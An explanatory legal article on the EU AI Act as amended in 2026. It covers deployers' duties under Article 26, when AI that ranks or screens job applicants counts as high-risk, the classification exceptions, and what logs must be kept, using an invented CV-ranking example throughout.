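# Traceability, human oversight and monitoring under the EU AI Act when AI influences decisions about people

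## How the Act divides duties between those who supply AI and those who use it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, banning a small number of practices, setting strict conditions for "high-risk" systems, requiring openness about certain others and leaving most software alone. Systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit are mostly high-risk. For high-risk systems, the Act splits responsibility between the business that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it.

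In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which mainly delays the rules that apply to decisions about people. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, say this is because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would apply the rules. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended text as it stood on 30 July 2026.

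### Providers, deployers and the purpose of a system

The Act's high-risk rules apply only to "AI systems". Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Much software does not meet this definition. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text published on 19 May, even some automated decision-making systems fall outside the Act. A spreadsheet formula that rejects every applicant without a driving licence is probably one of them, because it infers nothing.

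The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. One organisation can be both provider and deployer of the same system, as when an employer's own engineers build a screening tool for in-house use under the company's name.

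In an invented example, a private company in the EU advertises a post and receives 400 applications. It has bought a CV-ranking tool from a software vendor, which sells the tool under its own name for this use and first put it on the market in 2028. The tool scores each CV and sorts the applicants from highest to lowest. A recruiter on the company's staff uses the list to decide whom to invite to interview. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. The recruiter has no separate role, because they use the tool under the company's authority.

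A tool's classification under the Act depends heavily on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions for use, the sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. The instructions for use are the information that the provider supplies to tell the deployer, in particular, what the system is for and how to use it properly. The provider therefore has considerable but limited influence over how its product is classified. Under the draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid high-risk classification if the provider's examples and product positioning promote those uses. The European Commission would look at all the materials together.

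A system whose intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act is, as a rule, high-risk, subject to an exception that depends on whether it materially influences decisions. The annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, among them credit scoring and public benefits
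- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The annex names particular uses within each area, so a system is not on the list merely because it relates to education or policing. The employment entry almost certainly covers the invented employer's tool, since it includes systems for recruitment or selection, "in particular" those that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, gives CV-sorting software as its example.

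### What Article 26 asks of a deployer

Most of the duties fall on the provider, who must design, document and assess a high-risk system before selling it. The deployer has fewer duties, which concern how the system is used and are set out mainly in Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the full text with a plain summary.

| Paragraph of Article 26 | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Take measures to ensure use in line with the instructions for use |
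| 2 | Assign human oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support |
| 4 | Ensure that input data is relevant and representative, where the deployer controls it |
| 5 | Monitor the system; report risks and serious incidents; suspend use if it may present a risk |
| 6 | Keep the system's automatic logs, where the deployer controls them, for at least six months |
| 7 | As an employer, tell workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace |
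| 8 | As a public authority, register, and do not use an unregistered system |
| 9 | Use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment |
| 10 | For after-the-fact biometric identification in criminal searches, obtain authorisation |
| 11 | Tell people that the system is used in making decisions about them |
| 12 | Cooperate with the authorities |

Paragraph 3 is missing from the table because it contains no duty. It preserves the deployer's other legal obligations and its freedom to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private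 company filling an ordinary vacancy does not have to carry out this assessment.

Several of the other duties depend on the duty to follow the instructions. Paragraph 5 requires monitoring "on the basis of the instructions for use", and paragraph 3 refers to oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The vendor's instructions therefore determine much of what the employer must do to comply. Suppose they state that the tool was tested only on German-language CVs for office jobs, and that a recruiter should read a sample of low-ranked CVs in every round. An employer that runs 400 Polish CVs for warehouse work through the tool, and reads only the top twenty, has departed from the instructions twice. It may also have breached paragraph 4, since it chose the input data.

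The employer must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", so giving the recruiter a manual is not enough. The employer might block uploads for job types that the instructions exclude, or make reviewing the sample of low-ranked CVs a step in the recruiter's workflow. Article 26 does not specify which measures are appropriate, and a small firm with one vacancy can reasonably argue that it needs less elaborate measures than a bank that hires all year.

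A system's intended purpose also depends on the provider's sales materials and statements, but Article 26 ties the deployer to the instructions alone. If a vendor advertises a tool for every kind of job in its brochure but limits it to office work in the instructions, the brochure counts when an authority decides what the vendor intended, but the employer must still follow the instructions. An employer that uses a system for a new purpose of its own can, in some circumstances, take on the provider's duties.

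Following the provider's instructions does not always protect the deployer. If a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, paragraph 5 expressly requires the deployer to inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and to stop using the system. Paragraph 2 also requires competent oversight, whether or not the provider's instructions are any good. In practice, thin instructions do leave the deployer worse off, since it has less to follow and less to monitor the system against.

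### When the duties begin

None of Article 26 applies yet. Under the amended Article 113, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit and benefits. The original date for these systems was 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

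If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards (Article 111(2), as amended). The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that the relevant date is when the first unit of a given "type and model" reached the EU market. Later units of the same type and model share its grace period as long as the design stays the same.

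If the vendor in the invented example had first sold the tool in March 2027 and never significantly altered its design, an employer buying a copy in 2029 would apparently have no duties to its 400 applicants under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers and banks have no equivalent deadline.

How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant design change, and software of this kind is updated often. The nearest defined term is "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment (the formal check that a high-risk system meets the requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. That definition is hard to apply to older systems, because a tool sold before the rules began may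 never have had such an assessment. It is unclear whether retraining the ranking model on a new year's CVs would end the exemption.

A second puzzle is that the Omnibus did not postpone three relevant articles. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Article 113 delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers. On the wording of Article 113, the three articles have therefore applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026.

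The drafting history supports that literal reading. The old Article 113 had delayed the product-related classification rule together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", a phrase broad enough to cover duties anywhere in the Act. The new text names only three sections. A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems*, accordingly lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products, and treats the amendment as having brought those duties forward. In its draft guidelines, however, the European Commission describes the classification rules "and the corresponding obligations" as postponed together. But that draft dates from May, two months before the final Omnibus, and is not binding.

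The literal reading is right about the dates, but Article 111(2) seems to leave it little practical effect on decisions about people. Any recruitment or credit system in use today was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, so the Act as a whole, including Articles 72, 73 and 86, applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. A simpler objection is that the three articles concern "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, has also been postponed.

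I would not call the matter closed, since the argument from Article 111(2) proves rather a lot.

Read literally, it would also exempt operators of existing high-risk systems from the Act's general transparency rules, which few people think it does. A job candidate rejected in spring 2027 could still cite Article 113 and demand an explanation under Article 86. The employer would have the stronger argument, but only the Court of Justice of the EU could settle the point authoritatively. Businesses do not seem to be treating August 2026 as the start of these duties either. A law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that everything the Omnibus did not postpone applies from then, but names transparency as the main new compliance task.

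### Fines and enforcement

A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a group with a turnover of €2 billion could face up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, and for the "small mid-caps" that have just outgrown that category, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. When setting the actual amount, authorities must weigh, among other things, how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what measures the company had in place.

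The breaches that attract this fine, listed in Article 99(4), include breaches of Article 26 but not of Articles 27, 72, 73 or 86. Each member state sets the penalties for breaching those four articles, under a general duty to penalise any infringement of the Act. Member states also decide whether, and how far, their own public authorities can be fined, which matters for benefits decisions. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same relief for smaller companies.

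National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises some systems, mainly those that a corporate group has built on its own general-purpose AI model (a model that can serve many purposes, such as the one behind a chat assistant). There are exceptions, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor. The AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same group; the European Parliament and Council state in recital 31 that other deployers "should remain subject to national supervision". If the CV-ranking vendor had also built the underlying model, the AI Office might supervise the vendor while a national authority supervised the employer, even though both cases concerned the same ranking.

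### Guidance and standards so far

An employer preparing for December 2027 has little official help. The Commission has published final guidelines on what an AI system is and on the prohibited practices, but its guidelines on which systems are high-risk still appear to be a draft. They were due on 2 February 2026, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported, and came out for comment in May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* gives 23 July as the extended end of the consultation and the end of 2026 as the Commission's target for adoption, though a compliance vendor's blog is a weak source for a date. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the main official developments as of 24 November and does not include adoption of the guidelines.

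The guidance that deployers need most is further off. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 (requirements for high-risk systems) and Articles 25 and 26 (the supply chain and deployers), but sets no deadline. The Commission's May draft described this guidance as still to come, and it does not appear to have been published since. Guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027. Uuk reports that a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

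The technical standards are also late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The others are still in development.

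A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. This presumption helps the vendor of a CV-ranking tool much more than the employer, because it applies to the system and not to how the employer uses it. A system that conforms to every standard can still be used by a recruiter who has no training and no time to look past the first page of the ranking.

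## When AI counts as influencing a decision

Three provisions of the AI Act use different tests for when a system's role in a decision matters. Under Article 6(3), a system covered by Annex III can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people about high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on such a system's output and that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

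### Three tests that can disagree

| Provision | What the test examines | Who applies it first, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3) | Whether the system, used as intended, materially influences decisions | The provider, before sale |
| Article 26(11) | Whether the system makes decisions about people or helps to make them | The deployer, when using the system |
| Article 86 | Whether one decision had serious effects that the person considers harmful | The person affected, afterwards |

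A system materially influences a decision if it has an "impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making". This definition, which the European Commission takes from recital 53 of the Act, covers decisions by people as well as by machines. A suitability score has such an impact even when a recruiter makes the final decision, while an interview reminder does not.

Articles 26(11) and 86 apply only to high-risk systems. If Article 6(3) exempts a system, neither article applies, however serious the decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool checks an applicant's professional credential, such as a bar membership number, against an official registry and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Staff follow up any problem by hand. The Commission treats the tool as exempt because it confirms a fact and does not otherwise assess the candidate.

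Suppose the registry has misspelled a lawyer's name, the tool returns "not confirmed", and a busy HR officer rejects her without checking. The tool helped produce the decision, and losing the job probably affects her significantly. (Article 22 of the GDPR uses almost the same phrase, and its recital 71 gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example.) But the tool is not high-risk, so the AI Act doesn't require the employer to tell her about it or explain its role.

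A high-risk system can also meet one test but not another. If the invented employer's tool ranks an applicant seventh out of 400 and the recruiter invites her to interview, the employer must tell her about the tool, but she has no right to an explanation because no decision has gone against her. An AI system that controls water pressure in a city's supply may be high-risk without making or assisting any decision about a particular person.

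The Act is harder to apply to tools that search for candidates who have not applied. The Commission classes as high-risk a tool that searches social media, job boards and an agency's own CV database and produces a shortlist. *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a response of 15 July from the software industry's trade association, BSA, objects that a business might have to inform everyone on a recruitment platform that it had used such a tool, and that the tool had not picked them for a job they never applied for. The second part overstates the duty, since Article 26(11) requires the deployer to tell people that they are subject to the system, not the result. The first part is a real problem because, on a literal reading, everyone whose profile the tool assessed is "subject to" it. It is doubtful that the people it passed over have also received a "decision" that they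 could challenge under Article 86, since no recruiter considered them.

### The four exceptions

The Omnibus left the exceptions in Article 6(3) as they were, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. A system that falls under Annex III is not high-risk if its provider intends it for any one of these:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
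- preparing for an assessment of a kind that Annex III covers

The relationship between this list and the general test of material influence is less clear. In its draft, the European Commission says that a system that meets one condition can be exempt even if some risk remains, without a separate risk assessment. But in the same paragraph it says that the conditions must be read narrowly, in light of the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome. Material influence is therefore a guide to interpreting the four conditions, not a fifth condition.

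The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, wants a stricter rule. It argues that a system that materially influences decisions should stay high-risk even where it appears to meet a condition, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. This would matter for a tool like the registry checker, which performs a narrow task but can end an application by giving a wrong answer.

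Recital 53's examples of narrow procedural tasks are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The European Commission adds the examples of a tool that sorts school applications by the grade applied for and one that flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them. The exception does not cover tools that make value judgements. A tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores or ranks them, does more than a narrow procedural task because it shapes how a person then assesses the case.

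The exception for improving finished work applies only if a person has already completed an activity and produced a result, which the system then refines. For example, a consultancy might use a writing assistant to polish promotion reports after managers have chosen their ratings and written their reasons. The assistant may correct the style and flag biased wording, but it must not produce a materially different result or alter the legal or economic position of anyone affected. A tool that reads a recruiter's finished shortlist and proposes five other names would not qualify for the exception.

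A system that detects decision patterns can have a larger role, since its output may lead a person to reconsider a decision. A person must complete the assessment before the system compares it with earlier ones. The system must not derive criteria from those earlier decisions and propose a new assessment. If it finds a discrepancy, it should give a reviewer enough information to reconsider the whole case. The Commission's recruitment example is a tool that uses anonymised data to audit past hiring decisions for bias and takes no part in current recruitment.

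A preparatory task takes place before the assessment begins, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. The preparatory task's possible impact on the later assessment must be very low. A tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can qualify, because it supplies general information and does not analyse the claimant's case. The exception does not apply if the tool recommends refusing the claimant, because the Commission considers that a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role" even though the officer can reject it.

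### Profiling rules out every exception

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Estimating how well an applicant would do a job is clearly profiling. The European Commission notes that grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody uses the groups to predict or judge anything about them.

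This rule applies whether or not the tool influences a decision. Suppose the invented employer's tool predicts each applicant's future performance, but the recruiter never opens the predictions and reads all 400 CVs in order of arrival. The tool has not influenced the decision, but it is still high-risk because its provider intends it for recruitment and it profiles the applicants. A rejected applicant would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, since the employer did not base the decision on the tool's output.

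A provider also loses the exception if its tool profiles people other than the applicants. In another of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from a company's usual hiring pattern. This might qualify as pattern detection, but the tool counts as profiling because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

### Adding a person, or splitting the system

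According to the European Commission, a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class by requiring a recruiter to approve every rejection. A system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which suggests that a system can have an overseer and still be high-risk.

A person's role can still be evidence for an exception. If managers finish their evaluations before a writing assistant edits them, that sequence helps show that the assistant only improves completed work. The provider must show that the system's task is limited, and a promise that somebody will check the output does not show this. Angene (2026) likewise writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even when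 a human makes the final decision.

The Commission's examples also consider how much a tool influences decisions in practice, whatever the formal process. One example is a background-check tool that gives applicants a risk rating. The process formally includes a caseworker's review, but in practice the rating heavily influences who advances. This is in slight tension with the rule that classification depends on what the provider intends before sale, when no recruiter has yet used the tool. The provider therefore has to predict how customers will behave, which is not difficult for a tool that labels people "high risk" in large recruitment rounds.

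Dividing a product into modules does not exempt it from high-risk classification. Suppose a vendor sells one module that converts CVs into structured fields, another that compares them with the job description and a third that displays the best five. The conversion module might be exempt on its own. But if the modules' joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the European Commission would classify the combination as one system. It would treat AI agents that perform linked actions towards a high-risk purpose the same way. A function stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that influence the decision. A calendar module that books interviews after the recruiter has chosen the candidates would probably be exempt.

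BSA complains that this treats the developer of a component as the developer of the whole high-risk system. The Commission's draft partly supports that reading. One paragraph describes the combination as a single system, whose provider may be someone other than the component's developer, but another removes the exception from the component itself once it forms part of such a system. If an employer connects a converter from one firm to a ranking tool from another, it is unclear who is responsible for the result.

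### Where CV tools fall

The draft's employment examples, applied to five common functions of CV software, suggest these results:

| Function | Likely class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sort CVs by date of arrival | Exempt | The order involves no judgement of applicants |
| Extract stated skills into a database | Exempt | The tool organises facts for recruiters to search |
| Summarise each CV | Doubtful | Selecting facts may amount to evaluating them |
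| Rank applicants by suitability | High-risk | The tool evaluates and profiles applicants |
| Reject applicants automatically | High-risk | The tool filters applications and determines outcomes |

Ranking applicants is the clearest case of AI influencing a decision. The European Commission describes a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores, a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit". The tool is high-risk because its output is a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though they may override it. The invented employer's tool fits this description almost exactly. An AI system that rejects applicants without a recruiter's involvement has even more influence on the decision.

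Sorting applications by date should be harmless under the draft, but if the employer closes the vacancy after reading the first 50 CVs, an applicant's place in the queue may decide the outcome. The order has this effect because of the employer's reading rule, not any judgement by the tool, and the provider may not have intended it. Simple sorting by timestamp may not involve an AI system at all.

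For skill extraction, the European Commission gives the example of a tool that recognises and organises information in CVs and puts it in an internal database that recruiters can search. The Commission considers this tool exempt, though the draft calls the task "narrow procedural" while citing the exception for preparatory tasks. The tool would not be exempt if it assessed how well a profile matches the job, or produced competence profiles that determine who reaches the shortlist. A tool that copies "Python" from a CV into a "skills" field is exempt, but if it infers from a job title that the applicant is probably good at negotiation, it is evaluating the person and may well be profiling.

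Even a tool that only extracts information from CVs can affect who gets a job. If it misses a welding certificate on page three, a recruiter who searches for "welding" will never see that applicant. The Commission nevertheless considers that organising CVs has no material impact on selection. It bases this view on the task the provider intends the tool to do rather than the harm a mistake can cause, so some errors that affect hiring fall outside the high-risk rules.

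The draft gives no employment example for summaries. A summary that ends "strong candidate for this role" evaluates the applicant and is not preparatory. A neutral summary is harder to classify, because shortening a CV means choosing which facts to keep. If recruiters also read the full CV, a provider can plausibly argue that the summary is supplementary information. That argument is weak if the provider sells the tool as a replacement for reading CVs, because the summary then becomes the main basis for the decision. BSA asks the Commission to confirm that summarising falls below the threshold, which suggests that its members also find the draft unclear on this point.

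AI can also influence hiring before anyone applies. A tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter performs a narrow procedural task. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, the European Commission would class it as high-risk, because those requirements affect who can succeed. A tool that a jobseeker uses to improve their CV is outside the recruitment entry, because the employer has no control over it.

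### Who decides, and what the employer no longer owes

The provider decides whether an exception applies. Under Article 6(4), it must document its assessment before putting the system on the market or into service, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to national authorities on request. The Omnibus kept the registration duty, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. The European Commission expects the assessment to set out the system's intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile people.

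The Commission encourages deployers to look up an exempt system in the database before buying it, but Article 6(4) gives them no right to see the provider's assessment. An employer that wants a copy should ask for it in the contract. The assessment does not settle the classification, so if an authority later finds that the tool was high-risk, the employer may have been in breach of Article 26 without knowing it. A copy would at least help the employer show that it had not been careless.

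When an exception applies, the deployer has no duties under Chapter III, including those in Articles 26 and 27. The invented employer, for example, would not have to follow the vendor's instructions or tell applicants about the tool. Applicants would also have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The exception covers only the tool's intended use, so an employer that turns an exempt CV database into a ranking tool may make it high-risk and take on the provider's duties.

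The employer must still take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge they need to use AI in an informed way. It may not use AI to infer applicants' or workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The GDPR still applies to the applicants' personal data, and member states may give workers stronger protection than the AI Act does.

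### Are the exceptions too narrow, or too easy to claim?

Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers anticipate. BSA wants the Commission to exempt tools that decide whether an applicant has the necessary experience, provided that a recruiter sets the criteria in advance and reviews the results. It argues that such tools only apply a human's rule.

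This argument has some force, since the registry checker also applies a requirement that somebody else has set. But a registry contains a definite answer, while experience usually needs interpretation, such as whether two years of running a family shop counts as management experience. The Commission's candidate-sourcing example also counts against BSA's position. In that example, recruiters choose the years of experience and the technical skills in advance, and the tool is still high-risk because it selects people. The final guidelines could reasonably exempt a tool that only checks for a forklift licence, but it would be harder to justify exempting one that determines what counts as relevant experience.

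BSA also asks for objective thresholds for material influence. The draft is open to this criticism because it refers in different places to systems that "materially", "appreciably" or "meaningfully" affect a process, without giving a way to measure any of these. A threshold could be based on how often the decision would have been different without the tool, but a provider classifying a new product has no such data. BSA proposes exempting tools whose outputs require substantive human interpretation. Almost any vendor of a ranking tool could claim that its outputs do, so the proposal would again let providers avoid the high-risk class by pointing to a human reviewer.

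CADE reports that CDT Europe, by contrast, thinks some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can remove a system from the high-risk class. It also thinks the guidelines should give more weight to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The registry checker is open to this criticism because the Commission mentions manual follow-up when explaining why the tool is harmless, but the follow-up protects applicants only if staff do it.

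Authorities will probably start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need to document its reasons, as Secure Privacy points out. The European Commission can also change the exceptions through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation). Under Article 6, it may add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that certain Annex III systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

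Self-assessment raises a different concern, because a vendor benefits commercially from finding its own product exempt and no authority has to approve that finding before sale. CDT Europe's criticisms, as CADE summarises them, are about where the line should fall, not about providers applying it to themselves. The European Commission relies on later supervision to address the concern. Under Article 80, market surveillance authorities can evaluate a system that its provider considers exempt and require the provider to bring it into compliance. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to circumvent the rules.

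BSA fears that authorities will use these powers against vendors who make honest mistakes. It asks for a transition period and for criteria that separate circumvention from reasonable disagreement. The draft already makes the fine depend on circumvention, so a vendor with a careful assessment dated before the sale should have a good defence. Clearer criteria would still help, particularly for products such as CV summarisers, where competent lawyers could disagree.

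Registration has a larger gap. A provider who accepts that its system falls under Annex III but claims an exception must register it, while a provider who concludes that its system is outside Annex III does not. The European Commission's draft leaves room for that second conclusion in recruitment. It says that software that displays an unaltered employment history "may fall outside scope", while a tool that organises CVs is within Annex III but exempt. These products could be hard to tell apart, so a cautious vendor might register its tool in the public database while a competitor with a very similar tool does not. Authorities and employers would then be unable to find the competitor's tool there.

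## Traceability: what must be recorded, by whom and for how long

Every high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically while it runs. These records, which the Act calls logs, are meant to provide traceability, the ability to reconstruct later how the system functioned. In the invented example, the vendor must build its CV-ranking tool to produce logs, and the vendor and the employer must each keep the logs they control. Neither has to record why the recruiter rejected a particular applicant.

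### Who keeps what

Under Article 12(1), a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. Article 13(3)(f) requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. The provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26(6).

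The retention period for both must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose and last at least six months, unless EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other institutions that follow EU financial rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation those rules require. The European Commission's plain summary of Article 26 mentions only the six months, so a reader could easily miss that the appropriate period may be longer. The Act doesn't give a starting date, but the natural reading is that the period runs from the creation of each entry.

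Article 12 requires a system to be able to log, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require people to keep the logs it generates, but no article expressly requires the employer to leave logging switched on. An employer that switched it off would probably still breach Article 26, because the instructions for use will normally require logging, and without logs the employer would have little to monitor the system with.

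A competent authority can make a reasoned request for access to the logs that a provider controls (Article 21(2)). A provider outside the EU must appoint an EU representative who can give the same access. Deployers have only a general duty to cooperate with authorities (Article 26(12)), though an authority would probably treat a refusal to hand over logs as a breach of that duty. None of these articles gives applicants access, although the GDPR's right of access may cover log entries about them.

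The provider must also keep the technical documentation, which describes the system and shows that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation, its quality management documents and its declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. The period runs from that date rather than from each decision, so if the CV tool was first sold in 2028, the period ends in 2038, even if employers are still using the tool. The technical documentation can show how the tool works and how well it performed in tests, but not what score it gave anyone.

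### What the logs are for

Under Article 12(2), logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. These three purposes all concern how the system behaves, and none is to reconstruct a decision about one person. Summaries can make the duty sound broader. For example, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrotechnical association, includes accountability among the aims of record-keeping, although Article 12 does not use that word.

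Individual results still matter for these purposes, because a system can "present a risk" by endangering fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. If the CV tool's logs contained only averages, nobody could check whether it marks down older applicants.

The Act lists minimum contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Its logs must contain at least:

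- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item requires a record of human involvement. Article 26(10) similarly requires the police to document in the case file each use of a system that identifies people from recordings. The Act has no such rule for recruitment, credit or benefits, and its inclusion elsewhere suggests that the legislature omitted it deliberately. The vendor of a CV tool can therefore choose what to log, as long as the logs give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

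### Logs, decision records and explanations

People often use "the record" for three different things:

| | What it contains | Who produces it | Does the AI Act require it in recruitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System log | Events in the tool | The tool, automatically | Yes |
| Decision record | What the recruiter decided, and why | The recruiter | No express duty |
| Explanation | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision | The employer, for the applicant | On request, if Article 86 applies |

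A log might show that the tool gave an applicant 41 points out of 100, but not whether the recruiter looked at the score or rejected her because the post had already been filled. A recruiter's note that she "lacked warehouse experience" would not show why the tool scored her so low. The employer needs both records to write a good explanation, and if neither is kept, it has to rely on the recruiter's memory.

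The log and the decision record can overlap. The tool can log the recruiter's click on "reject", but it records nothing if the recruiter sends the rejection from an ordinary email account. Other laws may require some of the missing records. Public authorities, for example, often have to give written reasons when they refuse a benefit, which creates a decision record regardless of the AI Act.

### A log entry for one rejected applicant

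Suppose applicant 217 applies for a warehouse job. The tool cannot read the second page of her CV, which lists her experience, and ranks her 212th out of 400. The recruiter reads the top 40 CVs and rejects everyone else. The table sets out a useful record of her case. Most of the fields come from AESIA's *Guía de registros* (2025), a logging guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, and from iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a preview of the draft international standard on AI logging.

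| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Event | CV scored | Required in general terms |
| Time | 4 March 2029, 10:02 | Implied by the purposes |
| Version and settings | 4.2, warehouse jobs | Implied by the purposes |
| Input | Reference number of the CV file | Implied by the purposes |
| Output | 41 out of 100, rank 212 | Implied by the purposes |
| Warning | Page 2 unreadable | Implied by the purposes |
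| User | Recruiter 3 | Prudent |
| Human review | CV not opened | Prudent |
| Decision and reason | Rejected, outside top 40 | Prudent |
| Power to override | Recruiter 3, until 11 March | Prudent |

The law requires the tool to record relevant events automatically, but it doesn't name any of these fields. Scoring a CV is plainly a relevant event for a tool that scores CVs. The next five fields follow from the purposes of logging. Without the version number, for instance, nobody could tell whether a change in the results came from an update. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide from the appliedAI Institute, likewise connects a log of each output and its context to all three purposes. Such a log helps to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, detect gradual changes in performance and monitor the system in operation.

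The user's identity is a borderline case. Article 12 concerns how the system functions and requires people's identities only for biometric identification. But a cautious lawyer might call this field implied, because an employer can hardly check how its staff use the tool without knowing who used it. The last three fields describe what the recruiter did or could have done. The tool can fill them in only if the recruiter works inside it. Otherwise, somebody has to write them down.

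### A complaint in month eight

In November, applicant 217 complains that the employer rejected her in March because of her ethnic origin. The employer deleted its logs in September, once they were six months old. The deletion was lawful only if six months was an "appropriate" period to keep a recruitment tool's logs.

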